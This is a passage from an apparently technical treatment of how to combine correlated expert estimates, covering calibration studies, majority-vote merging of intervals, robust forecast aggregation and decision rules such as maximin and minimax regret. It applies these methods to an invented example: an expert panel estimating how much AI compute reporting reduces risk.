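We can write each expert's error as a common part $c$, which is the same for everyone, plus an individual part $u_i$, which is independent of the rest. The common part has variance $r\sigma^2$ and the individual part $(1-r)\sigma^2$. The squared standard error of the panel's mean is then

$$\text{SE}^2=r\sigma^2+\frac{(1-r)\sigma^2}{n}$$

Only the second term shrinks as the panel grows. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) makes the same split and describes the first term as a constant error due to correlation. For the eight experts with $r=0.5$, both parts of each expert's error have a standard deviation of 7.1 points. Recruiting an unlimited number of similar experts would reduce the standard error from 7.5 to 7.1.

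The error that all the experts share behaves just like the additive bias of the previous section. Suppose every expert's estimate for compute reporting is 6 points too high because they all trusted the same flawed report. One analyst might call this a bias of 6 points, while another might attribute it to correlated errors that happened to push the panel upwards this time. On a single question, nothing distinguishes the two descriptions.

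Persistent bias can be distinguished from correlated error only over many questions. Suppose a panel answers four calibration questions, and its common errors are +2, +8, +5 and +9 points. Their average, +6, is the panel's persistent bias. The errors vary around that average with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, and a correlation describes this variation. An analyst who subtracts 6 points from the next estimate should allow for a remaining common error of about 3.2 points. Using the root mean square of the original errors, 6.6 points, would make the allowance about twice as large as it should be, because that figure includes the bias already subtracted.

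An analyst can easily make the same mistake with the range of bias factors from 0.5 to 3. The evidence for that range comes from comparing panels' average forecasts with the results of particular experiments, such as the flu messages. Each comparison includes both the forecasters' general optimism and whatever misled them about that experiment. An analyst who uses the range to cover everything the eight experts might have got wrong together has already allowed for the common error $c$. The standard error should then be 2.5 points, which covers only the individual errors, because using 7.5 would count $c$ twice.

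An analyst could also define the bias range more narrowly, as the average optimism of AI experts over many policies. The range would then exclude any mistake specific to compute reporting, and the analyst would have to account for that mistake with a correlation between experts. Either approach works if the analyst states which errors the bias range includes.

### How strongly experts' errors correlate

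Researchers can measure correlation between experts when a panel also answers calibration questions. Delft University of Technology has collected many such studies, on subjects from volcanoes to office rents. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, examined 28 of its panels. For each question, they recorded only whether each expert's central estimate was above or below the true value, then tested whether the experts' patterns looked independent.

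One panel of eight experts estimated how material released in a nuclear accident would disperse. All eight were too low on 8 of the 23 calibration questions and too high on another 2. Given how often each expert was too low or too high, independent experts would be expected to all err in the same direction on fewer than one of the 23 questions. The average correlation between the experts was about 0.55, which makes the eight worth about 1.7 independent experts. Averaging cannot cancel errors in the same direction, and *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* gives this as the reason large groups gain little when their judgements are strongly correlated.

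Kallen and Cooke rejected independence at the 5% level in 12 of the 26 panels with a reported result, and they thought many people would have expected stronger evidence of dependence. They rejected it in 10 of the 11 panels with at least 19 calibration questions but in only 2 of the 15 with fewer, probably because those 15 had too little data to detect the correlation. The other panel with at least 19 questions consisted of five investment managers forecasting office rents, and even their errors had an average correlation of 0.32 on the first 16 questions.

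Recording only "above" or "below" also discards the size of each error. If two experts' errors follow a joint normal distribution centred on zero, a correlation of 0.55 between the directions of their errors corresponds to a correlation of about 0.76 between the errors. The method also misses constant bias. If every expert were too high on every question, their records would not vary and no correlation could be calculated, however large their shared error.

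Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, analysed all 45 studies then in the Delft database. Correlations between different experts' errors were more common than correlations between one expert's errors on different questions. Wilson also compared several ways of combining the estimates. In studies where experts' errors were correlated, models that allowed for this produced better forecasts.

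According to Williams and colleagues, Wilson found correlations between experts of 0.67 or higher in 93% of the studies. It is unclear whether a study counted if only one pair of experts reached 0.67, so this result may not be as much stronger than Kallen and Cooke's as it appears. Eight independent experts answering ten questions would have roughly a 40% chance of producing at least one such pair by chance. The figure is therefore good evidence that dependence is common, but poor evidence that a typical pair has a correlation of 0.67. Wilson's data also date from before 2006, as Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) note in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*.

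Cooke's 2025 study found an average correlation of 0.39 between experts in where the true value fell within their stated distributions. This measure preserves more information than recording only "above" or "below". The study covers 698 experts on 40 panels, each with at least ten experts and ten calibration questions. The assumption of no dependence failed for most of the experts, but they were much less alike in whether their 90% intervals contained the true value.

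With a correlation of 0.39, the eight experts on compute reporting would be equivalent to 2.1 independent ones, and the standard error of their mean would be 6.2 points. But 0.39 is an average over 40 panels, and the correlation in any one panel may be far from it. Williams and colleagues found pairwise correlations of −0.63, −0.02 and 0.68 among the three experts on motor neurone disease. A negative correlation helps because the two experts' errors tend to cancel. These correlations come from only ten questions, however, and a 95% interval for the highest runs from about 0.1 to 0.9.

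Estimating every relation between experts separately would take far more data. If eight experts can each be above or below the true value, there are 256 possible patterns, and most of them cannot appear in a study with ten or twenty questions. *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) proves that the number of questions needed to learn the best way of combining forecasts can grow exponentially with the size of the panel when experts are dependent, but need not grow at all when they are independent. Assuming the same correlation for every pair makes the problem manageable, but would misdescribe a panel split between two schools of thought.

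None of these studies measured the errors of experts on AI policy. The correlation could be higher than 0.39 in a young field where many people rely on the same few reports, or lower on a panel that includes economists, engineers and former inspectors. Without calibration questions for the panel, an analyst can calculate the standard error for several values of $r$, or use a method that doesn't require knowing the correlation.

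## Combining estimates when their dependence is unknown

Some methods don't require knowing the correlation between the experts' errors, and their results hold however those errors are related. Because the results must cover the worst case, they are often more cautious than results that assume a moderate correlation. Several of these methods combine the experts' 90% intervals and are only as reliable as those intervals.

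### Union, intersection and averages

The union of the eight intervals contains every value that at least one expert finds plausible, and runs from 0% to 40%. It misses the true effect only if all eight intervals miss it. If one expert's 90% intervals contain the truth nine times in ten, the union contains it at least that often, even if the other seven experts are unreliable and nobody knows which one is good. The drawback is that adding a ninth expert can make the union wider, and so less informative, but never narrower.

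The intersection contains only the values that all eight experts find plausible. Here it is empty, because A's interval ends at 5% and H's begins at 10%. Its coverage, the share of questions on which it contains the true value, can also be very low. Suppose each expert's interval misses the true value on 10 questions out of 100, and no two intervals miss on the same question. Then at least one interval misses on 80 questions, so the intersection contains the true value on only 20.

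Averaging the endpoints of the eight intervals gives a range of 3.6% to 18.4%. If all eight intervals contain the truth, so does their average, but one expert who is wildly wrong can pull the average away from it. The guaranteed coverage is therefore 20%, no better than for the intersection. Cooke and colleagues give the example of two experts whose 90% intervals are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. The averaged interval, 5 to 6, is as narrow as either original and contains no value that either expert finds plausible.

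An analyst can instead average the experts' whole probability distributions. In the same example, this spreads the probability over the range from 0 to 11. If each side of each expert's distribution follows a normal curve, the middle 90% of the averaged distribution for the panel on compute reporting runs from about 1% to 28%.

*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2023) compared averaging experts' quantiles, such as the endpoints of their intervals, with averaging their distributions. It used 49 panels that had answered calibration questions. The averaged quantiles failed a test of accuracy at the 5% level in 28 panels, while the averaged distributions failed in only 2.

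Some researchers still defend averaging quantiles. *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* shows that averaging quantiles always gives a less spread-out forecast than averaging probabilities, with the same mean. Yu, Taylor and Meng point out in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining* that averaging probabilities can give a forecast that is too spread out. In the reef study, averaged 80% intervals contained the truth 77% of the time. But Cooke's results are a strong reason not to average endpoints when some of the intervals don't overlap.

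Averaging distributions also has a guarantee, provided that each expert's whole distribution is well calibrated. The true value then falls in the lowest 5% of each expert's distribution on 5% of questions. An old theorem implies that it falls in the lowest 5% of the averaged distribution on at most 10% of questions, and the same limit applies to the highest 5%. The middle 90% of the averaged distribution therefore contains the true value on at least 80% of questions, however the experts' errors are related. *Combining p-values via averaging* (Vovk and Wang, 2012) extends the theorem to other kinds of average.

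### The majority vote

*Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* (Gasparin and Ramdas, 2024) gives a method that obtains the same 80% guarantee from the intervals alone. The method keeps every value that lies in more than half of the intervals, here at least five of the eight. The intervals of A to E all contain 4%, those of D to H all contain 15%, and every value in between lies in at least five intervals. The count drops to four just below 4% and just above 15%, so the merged interval is 4% to 15%.

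The proof is short. Suppose that each of $K$ intervals misses the true value with probability at most $a$. Let $\varphi_i$ be 1 if expert $i$'s interval misses and 0 if it doesn't, so that the expected value of $\varphi_i$ is at most $a$. The merged set misses only if at least half of the intervals miss. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative reaches a level $t$ with probability at most its expected value divided by $t$. Taking $t=1/2$ gives

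$$P\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\varphi_i\ge\frac{1}{2}\right)\le 2\times\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}E[\varphi_i]\le 2a$$

Dependence doesn't matter because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the terms are related. For example, over 100 questions, eight experts with accurate 90% intervals miss 80 times in total. The vote fails only when at least four of them miss the same question, so it can fail on at most 20.

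A panel split equally between two schools of thought, A to D and E to H, can reach this limit. If one school is wrong on 10 questions out of 100 and the other on a different 10, the vote fails on 20. It would fail on only 10 if all eight experts always erred together, and about once in 200 questions if their errors were independent.

The analyst can also require more or fewer than five votes. By the same argument, if a value needs $k$ of the eight votes to be included, the merged set misses the truth with probability at most $8a/(9-k)$. The last three columns of the table show the guaranteed coverage when the experts' intervals really contain the truth 90%, 70% or 50% of the time.

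| Votes needed | Merged range (%) | If intervals cover 90% | If they cover 70% | If they cover 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (union) | 0 to 40 | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| 2 | 0 to 28 | 89% | 66% | 43% |
| 3 | 1 to 20 | 87% | 60% | 33% |
| 4 | 3 to 18 | 84% | 52% | 20% |
| 5 (majority) | 4 to 15 | 80% | 40% | 0% |
| 6 | 5, 6 to 9, and 10 to 12 | 73% | 20% | 0% |
| 7 | Empty | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 (intersection) | Empty | 20% | 0% | 0% |

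An advantage of a simple majority is that the merged interval is never wider than the widest original interval. But if the experts might be overconfident, requiring only three votes seems better. The merged interval widens from 4–15% to 1–20%. If each expert's interval contains the true effect only 70% of the time, the merged interval's guaranteed coverage rises from 40% to 60%.

To guarantee 90% coverage with a majority vote, an analyst needs 95% intervals from the experts. If the experts' beliefs follow a normal curve on each side, their 95% intervals are 1.19 times as wide as their 90% ones, and the vote gives an interval of 2.9% to 16.3%.

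An analyst can also give the experts unequal votes. If D, E and F took their figures from the same report, they might get a third of a vote each. A value then needs more than three of the six votes. The merged set has three pieces, 3% to 5%, 6% to 9% and 10% to 12%. Filling the gaps gives 3% to 12% and cannot lower the coverage. The guarantee holds only if the analyst chooses the weights before seeing the intervals.

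Gasparin and Ramdas show that an analyst can also add the experts in random order, take a majority vote after each addition and keep only the values that pass every vote. The resulting set is never larger than the ordinary majority set and has the same guarantee. Once the second expert is added, however, a value must lie in both experts' intervals to pass, and 3 of the 28 possible pairs on this panel have intervals that don't overlap. The chance that the method returns an empty set is therefore at least 3 in 28, or about 11%. Gasparin and Ramdas also advise against randomising when people are involved in the analysis, because they could repeat it until they liked the answer.

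*Exact grid-free confidence-region computation from dependent p-value functions under arbitrary dependence* (2026) describes voting at several confidence levels at once, which requires each expert to give several intervals. Each vote needs wider intervals than it would alone. For example, an analyst who checks all eight possible vote counts and wants the same 80% guarantee has to use 96.3% intervals for the vote that needs five experts.

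The ordinary majority vote is hard to improve on without more information. *Data-light Uncertainty Set Merging with Admissibility* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2024) proves that the vote is admissible in the paper's setting, meaning that no other non-random rule with the same guarantee is always at least as precise and sometimes more precise.

### Questions that divide the panel

The 80% guarantee is an average over all questions, including those on which the experts agree. The experts disagree on compute reporting. No value lies in more than six of their eight 90% intervals, so at least two of the intervals must miss the true value. This is only weak evidence of overconfidence, because even if the intervals were calibrated and independent, two or more would miss on about 19% of questions.

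But a visible disagreement can make the vote much less reliable. In the example of the two schools, either all eight intervals contain the true effect or exactly four do. The intervals on compute reporting have no value in common, so if they came from two such schools, one school would have to be wrong. The true effect would then lie in exactly four intervals, which means between 3% and 4% or between 15% and 18%. The majority range of 4% to 15% would certainly miss it.

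This case is extreme, but it shows why the guarantee does not mean there is an 80% probability that compute reporting removes between 4% and 15% of the risk.

### How often experts' intervals contain the truth

Gasparin and Ramdas prove that the majority vote misses the truth with probability at most twice the experts' average miss rate. If the experts' 90% intervals really contain the truth only 70% of the time, the vote is therefore guaranteed only 40% coverage. The guarantee is the same for four experts with 90% coverage and four with 50%, because their average miss rate is also 30%.

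Studies have often found coverage this low or lower. Soll, Palley and colleagues note in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that people's 90% intervals contain the truth as little as half the time. At that rate, the majority vote has no guaranteed coverage. Cooke and colleagues examined 530 experts on 49 panels and found that about three quarters failed a test of whether their stated probabilities were accurate. The panels averaged only about 12 calibration questions, too few to detect small errors, so many of the experts who failed must have been far off.

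In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) surveyed 140 British specialists, including epidemiologists and statisticians, in April 2020. The specialists gave 75% intervals for four quantities, such as the number of deaths in the United Kingdom by the end of the year. For the four quantities, 36%, 40%, 42% and 57% of the intervals contained the outcome. The median forecast for deaths was 30,000, and the official count was 75,346.

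A majority vote contains the truth exactly when more than half of the intervals do. It would have done so on one of these four questions. All four concerned the same epidemic, so they are closer to one test than to four. The researchers also recruited their specialists through social media. Still, the specialists did much better than the public, whose intervals contained the outcome between 8% and 20% of the time.

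Experts may judge their uncertainty less accurately when they forecast further ahead. According to Liberty Street Economics, the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, professional forecasters' stated uncertainty matched their actual errors on average for forecasts up to a year ahead, but not for longer ones. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports on a study of 16,559 economic forecasts whose forecasters were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time. Those forecasters received regular feedback, whereas experts on compute reporting have never had any because nobody has measured the effect they are estimating.

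One remedy is to ask experts for intervals at a lower confidence level. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* reports that Budescu and Du (2007) found 90% intervals too narrow, 70% intervals about right and 50% intervals too wide. *Health Opportunity Costs*, a study of health spending, asked for 80% intervals because people are usually less overconfident about these. The stated confidence level is then more trustworthy, but a majority vote over accurate 70% intervals still guarantees only a 40% chance that the combined interval contains the true value.

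The analyst can also widen the intervals before the vote. If the errors are normally distributed, an interval that contains the truth half the time must be 2.4 times as wide to contain it 90% of the time. The majority range, which was 4% to 15%, becomes about −5% to 25% when all eight intervals are stretched by this factor around the experts' central estimates.

Optimism among the experts also lowers coverage. If the panel overestimates the effect by a factor of 3, the true effect is 3.3%, which is outside the majority range. Majority voting cannot correct an error that most of the experts share, so the analyst has to extend the merged interval to allow for bias.

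### Combining probabilities

Experts sometimes give probabilities instead of intervals. For the eight experts who each moved from 10% to 20%, the right combined probability was 20% if they had all read the same report and 98.6% if their evidence was independent.

Robust forecast aggregation looks for a rule for combining forecasts that does well under any possible information structure. An information structure describes how likely the claim was at the start and what each expert might have learned. A rule's regret is the largest amount by which its expected squared error, under any of these structures, exceeds that of an imaginary observer who knows the structure and has seen every expert's evidence. The best rule has the least regret.

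Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky proved in *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2018) that if any information structure is possible, no rule for combining two experts' estimates has lower worst-case regret than ignoring both and always answering 50%. Suppose a reporting scheme works only if the law requires the file format that the regulator's software can read. The law is equally likely to require either of two formats, and the software is independently equally likely to read either one. One expert knows which format the law requires, and the other knows which one the software reads, so each gives the scheme a 50% chance of working. An analyst who sees only these two estimates can do no better than answer 50%, which has an expected squared error of 0.25, while someone with both pieces of information would make no error.

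Regret can be much smaller if the analyst can rule out such cases. If one expert knows everything the other knows and more, the best rule has a regret of 0.0225, or a typical gap of 15 percentage points from the observer's answer. Simple averaging has a regret of 0.0625, or a gap of 25 points. It does worst when one expert knows nothing and answers 50% while the other knows the truth and answers 0% or 100%.

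If the two experts have independent evidence, the analyst still needs to know the probability they started from. Arieli and colleagues use the average of the two forecasts as a guess, and then combine the evidence as if the guess were right. Forecasts of 10% and 40% imply a starting probability of 25%. The odds are 1 to 9 and 2 to 3, and the starting odds are 1 to 3, so the combined odds are

$$\frac{(1/9)\times(2/3)}{1/3}=\frac{2}{9}$$

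This corresponds to a probability of 18%, compared with a simple average of 25%. The rule's regret is 0.0260.

Not knowing the starting probability becomes a serious problem when there are many experts. If the eight independent experts had moved down from 30% to 20%, instead of up from 10%, the same answers would justify a combined probability of only 0.6%. Arieli and colleagues show that as the number of such experts grows, the regret of even the best rule approaches 0.25 again. An organiser can avoid this by also asking the experts what probability they would have given before seeing the evidence.

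Later work has improved the rules mainly for experts with independent evidence. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) gives a simple formula for two experts that lowers the regret from 0.0260 to just under 0.0226, almost the theoretical minimum. In a more realistic case, where experts learn about a hidden condition that makes the event more or less likely, as humidity does for rain, the formula has a regret of 0.0255, compared with more than 0.03 for the older rules tested. But if the analyst puts no limit on dependence, always answering 50% is still the best rule, even when the analyst knows how often each expert gives each forecast.

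Even a partial limit on dependence can be useful. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2026) describes work by Levy and Razin in which the analyst assumes that the correlation between sources is limited and considers the worst case within that limit. The same idea applies to the eight experts who moved from 10% to 20%. If their answers rest on one or two independent reports, the combined probability is between 20% and 36%. If they could rest on as many as eight, the upper end rises to 98.6%.

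### Relying on the best expert

De Oliveira and colleagues allow any correlation between sources, but assume that the decision maker knows how accurate each source is by itself. They look for the decision rule with the highest guaranteed payoff, rather than minimizing regret. If there are two possible states of the world and two possible actions, the best rule is to follow the most useful source and ignore the others.

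Their example is a treatment that is worth 30 to a patient with Covid and −20 to a patient with flu. Patients are equally likely to have either. A cough appears in 90% of Covid cases and 50% of flu cases, and a fever in 50% of Covid cases and 90% of flu cases. Nobody knows how often the two symptoms occur together. Treating everyone with a cough gives an average payoff of

$$\frac{1}{2}\,(0.9\times30-0.5\times20)=8.5$$

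Treating everyone without a fever has a payoff of 6.5. If the symptoms were independent within each disease, the best rule would be to treat patients who have a cough or no fever, and its payoff would be 8.75. Under the worst correlation, its payoff is only 7.5. Compared with a baseline payoff of 8.5, using both symptoms therefore gains 0.25 if they are independent and loses 1 in the worst case.

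A government that only has to decide whether compute reporting is worth its cost could apply the same rule and follow its best expert, but it doesn't know who that is. Following A would give an estimate of 2%, and following H would give 24%. De Oliveira and colleagues report that Arieli, Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and Zabarnyi (2025) proved that following one expert at random is optimal in the worst case when the experts look equally good.

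Ignoring seven experts to guard against correlations that may never occur can also make the estimate much less accurate. If the errors had a correlation of 0.39, the average Cooke found across 40 panels, the mean of eight equally accurate experts would have a typical error about 30% smaller than one expert's.

With more than two actions, several experts can be useful. The decision maker puts the actions in order and, for each neighbouring pair, consults the expert who is best at choosing between them. A government choosing among no rule, a duty to report, and a duty to report with powers to stop a training run would need at most two experts. One might know whether officials can learn anything from reports, and the other whether they would use the extra powers well.

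### Asking experts about one another

The organiser can also reduce the problem of unknown dependence by asking more questions. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) shows that asking one expert to predict another's answer can reveal what both experts know.

Suppose two experts start from an estimate of 5%. A report they have both read raises it by 4 percentage points. The first expert has private evidence that adds 1 point, and the second has private evidence that subtracts 2. They answer 10% and 7%, which average 8.5%, but all the evidence together supports 8%. The organiser asks the first expert to predict the second's answer. The first expert knows only the shared part of the second's evidence, and so predicts 9%. The analyst subtracts 9% from each answer to find the effects of the private evidence, +1 and −2 points, and adds both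 to 9% to get 8%.

In one model, asking each expert one well-chosen extra question is enough to combine all the evidence perfectly. The model assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent and add up, and that experts know which pieces their colleagues have seen. Real experts often won't know this. Even so, the extra question takes little effort, and a large gap between an expert's own answer and their prediction of a colleague's suggests that the expert has evidence the colleague lacks.

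### Dependence between events

Dependence between events is a separate problem from dependence between experts. Suppose all eight experts correctly put the probabilities of the three steps to a successful report (filing, noticing the danger and acting in time) at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. The experts then share no error, but the three probabilities still don't determine how often all three steps succeed.

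If the steps are independent, the joint probability is $0.8\times0.5\times0.4=0.16$. It could be higher if a well-funded regulator is better both at noticing dangers and at acting on them. It could be lower if the developers with the most obviously dangerous plans are the least likely to file. The Fréchet bounds give the full range for any three events:

$$\max(0,\;p_1+p_2+p_3-2)\le P(\text{all three})\le\min(p_1,p_2,p_3)$$

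Here the probability that all three steps succeed is between 0 and 0.4. Suppose that out of 100 dangerous training runs, developers report 80, an official notices 50, and someone acts on 40. The probability is 0.4 if all 40 runs acted on are among the 50 noticed, and all 50 of those are among the 80 reported. It can be 0 because the steps fail 20, 50 and 60 times, and those 130 failures are enough for every run to have at least one.

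The bounds are narrower when each step is likely to succeed. Probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9 give a range from 0.75 to 0.9. By the same formula, eight events that each have probability 0.9 all happen with a probability of at least $8\times0.9-7=0.2$, which is why the guarantee for the intersection of the experts' intervals is weak.

For compute reporting, the range from 0 to 0.4 is too wide to be very useful. If half of the total risk comes from models above the threshold, and timely action always prevents the harm, reporting could remove between 0% and 20% of the total risk. Under an assumption of independence, it would remove 8%.

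The organiser can remove this uncertainty by asking for the probability of each step given the previous ones. The expert estimates how likely the developer is to file a report, how likely an official is to notice the danger if the report is filed, and how likely someone is to act in time if an official notices. Multiplying the three answers gives the joint probability, whether or not the steps are independent. Answers of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 now give exactly 0.16. An expert who thinks officials usually act once they notice a danger might answer 0.7 to the last question, which gives 0.28.

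The wording has to make the condition explicit. If an expert takes the last question to mean "in what share of all cases will someone act on a report?", an answer of 0.4 already includes the earlier steps, and the joint probability is 0.4 instead of 0.16.

Stepwise questions don't remove the experts' own errors, and multiplying their estimates can compound those errors. If an expert overestimates each of the three probabilities by 20%, the product is 73% too high.

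The analyst should also multiply each expert's answers together before averaging across the panel. Suppose two experts are both certain that developers will file reports. One thinks officials will notice 90% of dangers but act on only 10% of those they notice, and the other thinks they will notice 10% and act on 90% of those. Each expert's answers imply that reporting works 9% of the time. Averaging the experts' answers for each step first gives 50% for both steps and a product of 25%, which neither expert believes.

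## Bounds on the benefit of compute reporting, and what to decide from them

The majority vote puts the effect of compute reporting between 4% and 15%, however the eight experts' errors are related. This range holds if the panel has no bias. If the bias is disputed, an analyst can widen the range to allow for it, and a government can compare the resulting bounds with the cost of the rule.

### From eight intervals to two bounds

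The calculation has four steps:

1. Before anyone sees the answers, choose how many votes a value needs, and ask the parties to the dispute for a bias range.
2. Collect the experts' 90% intervals and keep every value that lies in at least five of the eight. This gives 4% to 15%.
3. If the bias is a factor, divide the lower end by the largest factor in the range and the upper end by the smallest. If it is additive, subtract the largest bias from the lower end and the smallest from the upper end.
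4. State the bounds together with the assumptions behind them.

To see why step 3 works, suppose the experts overestimate by a factor $b$ but their intervals are otherwise sound. Each interval then contains $b$ times the true effect $\theta$ on 90% of questions, so the merged interval contains $b\theta$ on at least 80%. Whenever it does,

$$4\le b\theta\le 15,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \frac{4}{b_H}\le\theta\le\frac{15}{b_L}$$

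as long as $b$ is between $b_L$ and $b_H$. The correction adds no new misses, so the 80% guarantee still holds. The same argument works for an additive bias.

| Bias range | Bounds on the effect (%) | Width (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 4 to 15 | 11 |
| $b$ from 1 to 2 | 2 to 15 | 13 |
| $b$ from 0.5 to 2 | 2 to 30 | 28 |
| $d$ from 0 to 12 | −8 to 15 | 23 |

The dispute over whether experts might estimate only half of the true effect widens the bounds most, by 15 points. The sceptic's claim that they might estimate double the true effect adds only 2 points. But a government may care more about whether the rule could do harm than about whether the benefit could be 30% instead of 15%, and only the additive range includes the possibility of harm.

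The experts don't all need to have the same bias, because the analyst could correct each expert's interval before the vote. With factors from 1 to 2, E's interval of 4% to 18% becomes 2% to 18%, and D's 3% to 15% becomes 1.5% to 15%. Each corrected interval contains the true effect at least 90% of the time if that expert's own factor is between 1 and 2. A vote over the eight corrected intervals again gives 2% to 15%, so the bounds hold even if A is unbiased and H overstates the effect by a factor of 2.

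These bounds do not hold if the experts' intervals are too narrow. If their 90% intervals contain the truth only half the time, stretching them before the vote gives a merged range of about −5% to 25%. Dividing the lower end by 2, as in step 3, would raise it to −2.5%, so a negative lower end has to be divided by the smallest factor instead. That factor is 1 here, so the bounds are about −5% to 25%, or 30 points wide instead of 13. Doubt about the experts' calibration therefore widens the bounds more than the dispute over underestimation does.

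The bias range should cover only the experts' persistent optimism or pessimism, since their intervals should already allow for mistakes specific to this question.

### Costs and the break-even point

Whether an effect of 2% is worth having depends on the size of the risk and the cost of the rule. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an AI incident that does $50 billion of damage, and that compute reporting costs developers and the regulator $25 million a year. These figures, like the experts, are invented.

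The expected damage is $500 million a year, so each percentage point of relative reduction saves $5 million. The rule breaks even if it removes 5% of the risk. With a bias factor from 1 to 2, its net value is between −$15 million and +$50 million a year. With an additive bias from 0 to 12 points, it is between −$65 million and +$50 million. Even with no bias, the lower bound is a loss of $5 million.

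American agencies often use break-even analysis when they cannot quantify a rule's benefits. Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad*, doubts that it helps much in hard cases, because agencies that are too uncertain to give a single estimate may also be unable to give reliable highest and lowest values. The same objection applies to the eight experts, since overconfidence affects the ends of their intervals.

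Farber also worries that agencies leave unlikely but disastrous outcomes out of their analyses. He points to past failures to anticipate that terrorists would use passenger jets as weapons, or that a tsunami would cause a nuclear meltdown. Suppose an incident would probably do $20 billion of damage but has a 5% chance of doing $2 trillion. An analyst who considers only the likely figure expects $200 million of damage a year and concludes that reporting must remove 12.5% of the risk to break even. Including the unlikely case raises the average damage to $119 billion per incident, or $1.19 billion a year, so reporting needs to remove only 2.1% of the risk to break even.

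The probability of an incident matters just as much. With $50 billion of damage, the break-even point is 50% if the yearly risk is 0.1%, and 0.5% if the yearly risk is 10%. For bounds of 2% to 15%, the rule is certain to pay for itself if the yearly risk is above 2.5%, and certain not to if it is below about 0.33%. Two people who accept the same bounds can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the rule if their estimates of the yearly risk fall on opposite sides of that range.

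If the effect could be as low as −8%, no starting risk is high enough to guarantee that the rule is worthwhile, because a harmful rule does more damage when the starting risk is higher.

### Expected value, maximin and minimax regret

When the bounds include both gains and losses, a government needs some way to choose a policy. Manski describes three, and cautions that a choice made in any of these ways can be called reasonable but not optimal.

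The first is to maximise expected value. The government gives each possible effect a probability and adopts the rule if the expected net value is positive. Every percentage point is worth the same $5 million, so only the average effect matters, and it has to be above 5%. If the government considers only the two ends of the first bounds, the chance of the upper end has to be above 15/65, or 23%. For the last bounds, it has to be above 65/115, or 57%. People who disagree about the probabilities can still agree on the decision if their averages are on the same side of 5%.

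Under maximin, which requires no probabilities, the government picks the option whose worst result is best. Rejecting the rule has a net value of zero. Adopting it could lose $15 million in the first case and $65 million in the last, so the government rejects the rule in both.

Maximin would still reject the reporting rule if the best outcome were a gain of $400 million, because it compares options only by their worst outcomes. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023) prove in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* that, in a broad class of problems, maximin keeps the status quo whatever the data show. A government that followed maximin here would reject nearly every safety rule that costs money and has an unproven benefit.

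Maximin can also favour a new rule if the main uncertainty is about the danger. Suppose the yearly risk could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, and reporting removes between 2% and 15% of it. The worst expected loss is $5 billion a year without the rule and $4.925 billion with it, including the rule's $25 million cost, so maximin recommends adoption. The criterion can therefore make a government cautious about new laws or about AI, depending on which uncertainties the analyst includes.

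Minimax regret compares each option with the best one available in the same circumstances. If reporting removes 15% of the risk, a government that rejected it has a regret of $50 million a year, the gain it missed. If reporting removes only 2%, a government that adopted it has a regret of $15 million. Under this criterion, the government chooses the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, suggests imagining that the government must pay compensation for a wrong decision, so that maximum regret is the most it could have to pay.

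| Bias range | Net value ($ million a year) | Greatest regret if adopted | Greatest regret if rejected | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | −5 to 50 | 5 | 50 | Adopt |
| $b$ from 1 to 2 | −15 to 50 | 15 | 50 | Adopt |
| $b$ from 0.5 to 2 | −15 to 125 | 15 | 125 | Adopt |
| $d$ from 0 to 12 | −65 to 50 | 65 | 50 | Reject |

With only two options and a known value for the status quo, this amounts to checking whether the midpoint of the bounds is above the break-even point. The midpoint is 8.5% in the second row and 3.5% in the last. A government would make the same choices if it treated every effect within the bounds as equally likely and maximised expected value.

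The decision therefore depends heavily on the ends of the bounds and on who proposes them. If the additive bias could be anywhere from 0 to $D$ points, the midpoint is above 5% only when $D$ is below 9. If a sceptic persuades the others that they can't rule out a bias of 9 points, the decision is tied, and any larger figure decides it against the rule. If the parties instead consider only bias factors from 1 upward, the sceptic can't win this way, because the upper bound stays at 15% and the midpoint can't fall below 7.5%.

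Wider bounds can also make minimax regret less cautious. An analyst worried about overconfidence might replace the majority vote with the union of all eight intervals, which is 0% to 40%. Subtracting a bias of 0 to 12 points gives −12% to 40%, or a net value from −$85 million to +$175 million, and the government now adopts the rule. The decision changes without any new evidence that reporting works, because H's high estimate moves the upper end further than the other estimates move the lower end. Opocher notes that the worst cases used in minimax calculations are sometimes implausible, which critics often cite as a weakness of the approach. An analyst should therefore check whether the decision changes when the most extreme expert is left out.

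Minimax regret also gives equal weight to losses from adopting a harmful policy and gains missed by rejecting a beneficial one, whereas officials commonly require evidence that a new policy works before they adopt it. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, sees no intrinsic reason to favour the status quo. There may be a practical reason here, since a law can be hard to repeal and a race between developers hard to stop. A government could therefore give more weight to losses it causes by acting. In the first case, it would reject the rule only if it weighted those losses more than 3.3 times as heavily as missed gains.

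If the bounds are 2% to 15%, adopting compute reporting therefore seems more reasonable, unless the government has strong reasons to think the effect is near the bottom of the range. If the bounds are −8% to 15%, the decision depends on whether reporting could really increase the risk, and the government should examine that possibility directly before relying on any of the three criteria.

### Adopting part of a rule

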